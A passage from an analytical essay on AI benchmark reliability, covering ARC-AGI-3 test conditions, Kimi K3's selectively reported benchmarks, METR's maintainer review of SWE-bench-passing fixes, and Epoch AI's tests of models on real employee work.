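| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When both models used the standard software, Astra's best score was 54.9 points above Sol's, about 60% of the 92.1-point gap in the headline comparison. Even Astra's lowest score, 17.5%, was more than twice Sol's. The suspicion about the 99.9% figure was justified, but the improvement was still very large.

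Here too, the test conditions gave reason for caution. The programmer Simon Willison mentioned both of Astra's scores when he wrote about the launch, so the difference between them was public.

Some of the earlier failure on ARC-AGI-3 may also have come from the test conditions. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, Sol had done well at several commercial games with other software. One was Slay the Spire 2, which came out after Sol's training data ended, though it was not completely unfamiliar because it is a sequel to a popular game. Still, a score near zero on a new kind of test may be partly due to software that does not suit the model.

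It is less clear whether Astra's gain extends to other unfamiliar tasks. With OpenAI's adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It also invented a compact notation for each game's rules and used it to track its plans. This looks more like working out the games than reciting solutions. But OpenAI could have trained Astra on similar games after ARC-AGI-3 came out, and these scores cannot rule that out. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress toward generalization, but notes that the games have a narrow format, predictable rules and fixed goals. Results on a new kind of unfamiliar test will be better evidence of generalization than a higher score on ARC-AGI-3.

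### Kimi K3 on tests its developer did not report

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares these results with those of the leading American models. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

Outside tests partly confirmed Kimi K3's gains. It came third on Artificial Analysis's combined index, behind Fable 5 and Sol, and first in a web design contest. It was about level with Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips. But it scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath.

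scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at 155.5 (90% interval 153.9 to 158.2), using early outside results and some of Moonshot's own. That put the model about four to five months behind the best American models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an analysis for Epoch AI, gives Sol a score of 162. Kimi K3 was therefore probably well behind Sol on a broader collection of tests, although it beat Sol on more than half of Moonshot's.

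The choice of tests seems to explain much of the difference. Of the 35 benchmarks, 12 tested vision, 12 agents, 8 coding, and only 3 knowledge and reasoning. None was a serious test of mathematics, cybersecurity, biology or long documents. A count of wins gives a field with 12 tests four times as much weight as a field with 3, and no weight to a field the developer left out.

Readers could have taken the table's omissions as a warning here, because Kimi K3 turned out to be weak in two of the missing fields, mathematics and cybersecurity. Its results on ExploitBench showed the weakness in cybersecurity. A missing category doesn't prove that a model did poorly there, but readers can't infer its performance in that category from even gains in the others.

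The episode resembles CAISI's findings on DeepSeek V4, but it is not good evidence that Moonshot trained for particular tests. Kimi K3's coding results largely held up, and scaling01 made the estimate very soon after release, when few outside scores existed. An earlier estimate based only on the Artificial Analysis index was 158.3, so the figure changed by almost 3 points as more results came in.

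### Code that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified marks a bug fix as correct if it passes automated tests. In real projects, the maintainers who look after the code also decide whether a change is good enough to accept. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 fixes by five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

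Maintainers do not always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, approval rates were still 24 points below benchmark scores on average. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

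The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human fixes, so the 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure runs from about 55% to 81%. A model with a raw approval rate of 34% could therefore have an adjusted rate anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's error margins do not include this uncertainty.

A gap between scores and approvals does not prove that gains failed to carry over. Suppose a model's benchmark score rises from 30% to 60% while its approval rate rises from 15% to 30%. Half of its passing fixes are unacceptable at both points, but its users get twice as many acceptable fixes. METR estimated that approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When it included only models that had led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is strong evidence that the scores overstated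 how much of the work was usable, but weak evidence about whether the gains carried over.

Of the 95 tasks in the sample, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the SWE-bench tests on 51, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. Although Opus 4 passed nine more tasks than Sonnet 3.7, maintainers accepted hardly any more of its fixes. It produced working but poorly written solutions to many tasks that Sonnet 3.7 had failed outright. Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more tasks than Opus 4 and improved mainly in the quality of its code. SWE-bench scores alone would therefore have overstated the practical gain from Opus 4 and understated the gain from Sonnet 4.5.

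The models improved at the task, but the grading left out part of what maintainers wanted. Comparing more coding benchmarks would not have revealed this if they all graded code with automated tests. The cause was different in the SWE-bench training experiments, where models improved at one task but not at related ones.

Automated tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write these tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks and found a valid fix for only one.

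METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Human contributors can normally respond to comments, but each model had only one attempt and no chance to do so. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not apply to current models.

### Work for a real employer

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, with an average of 65%.

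In November, Hong tested the two successors and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's benchmark index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. If the two rounds of testing were comparable, Fable 5.2 gained 17 points over its predecessor on this work and GPT-6.2 Astra gained nothing.

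The gap between 65% and 82% is 0.90 logits. If each model's score on a test typically differs from its general level by 0.4 logits, as Epoch AI's figures suggested, the difference between two equally capable models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.57. A gap of at least 0.90 would then occur about 11% of the time, even between equally capable models. The result may reflect a real difference between the models at Epoch's kind of work, but it does not show that either model's benchmark scores were inflated.

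The previous models' benchmark profiles alone would not have predicted the gap in November. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra had a general index of 166, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 had a lower general index, 164, but scored 167 in software engineering. This was some reason to expect OpenAI's models to do worse at practical work, but the two models had tied on Epoch's tasks in October.

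Another test of professional work ranked the new models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. That weakness fits its predecessor's profile, but its first place overall shows that Epoch's result does not extend to professional work in general. "Real use" covers many kinds of work, so the best model for one employer may not be the best for another.

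Tests of paid work also show substantial gains over time. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or an animation, at least as well as a paid professional. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Better agent software may account for part of the rise.
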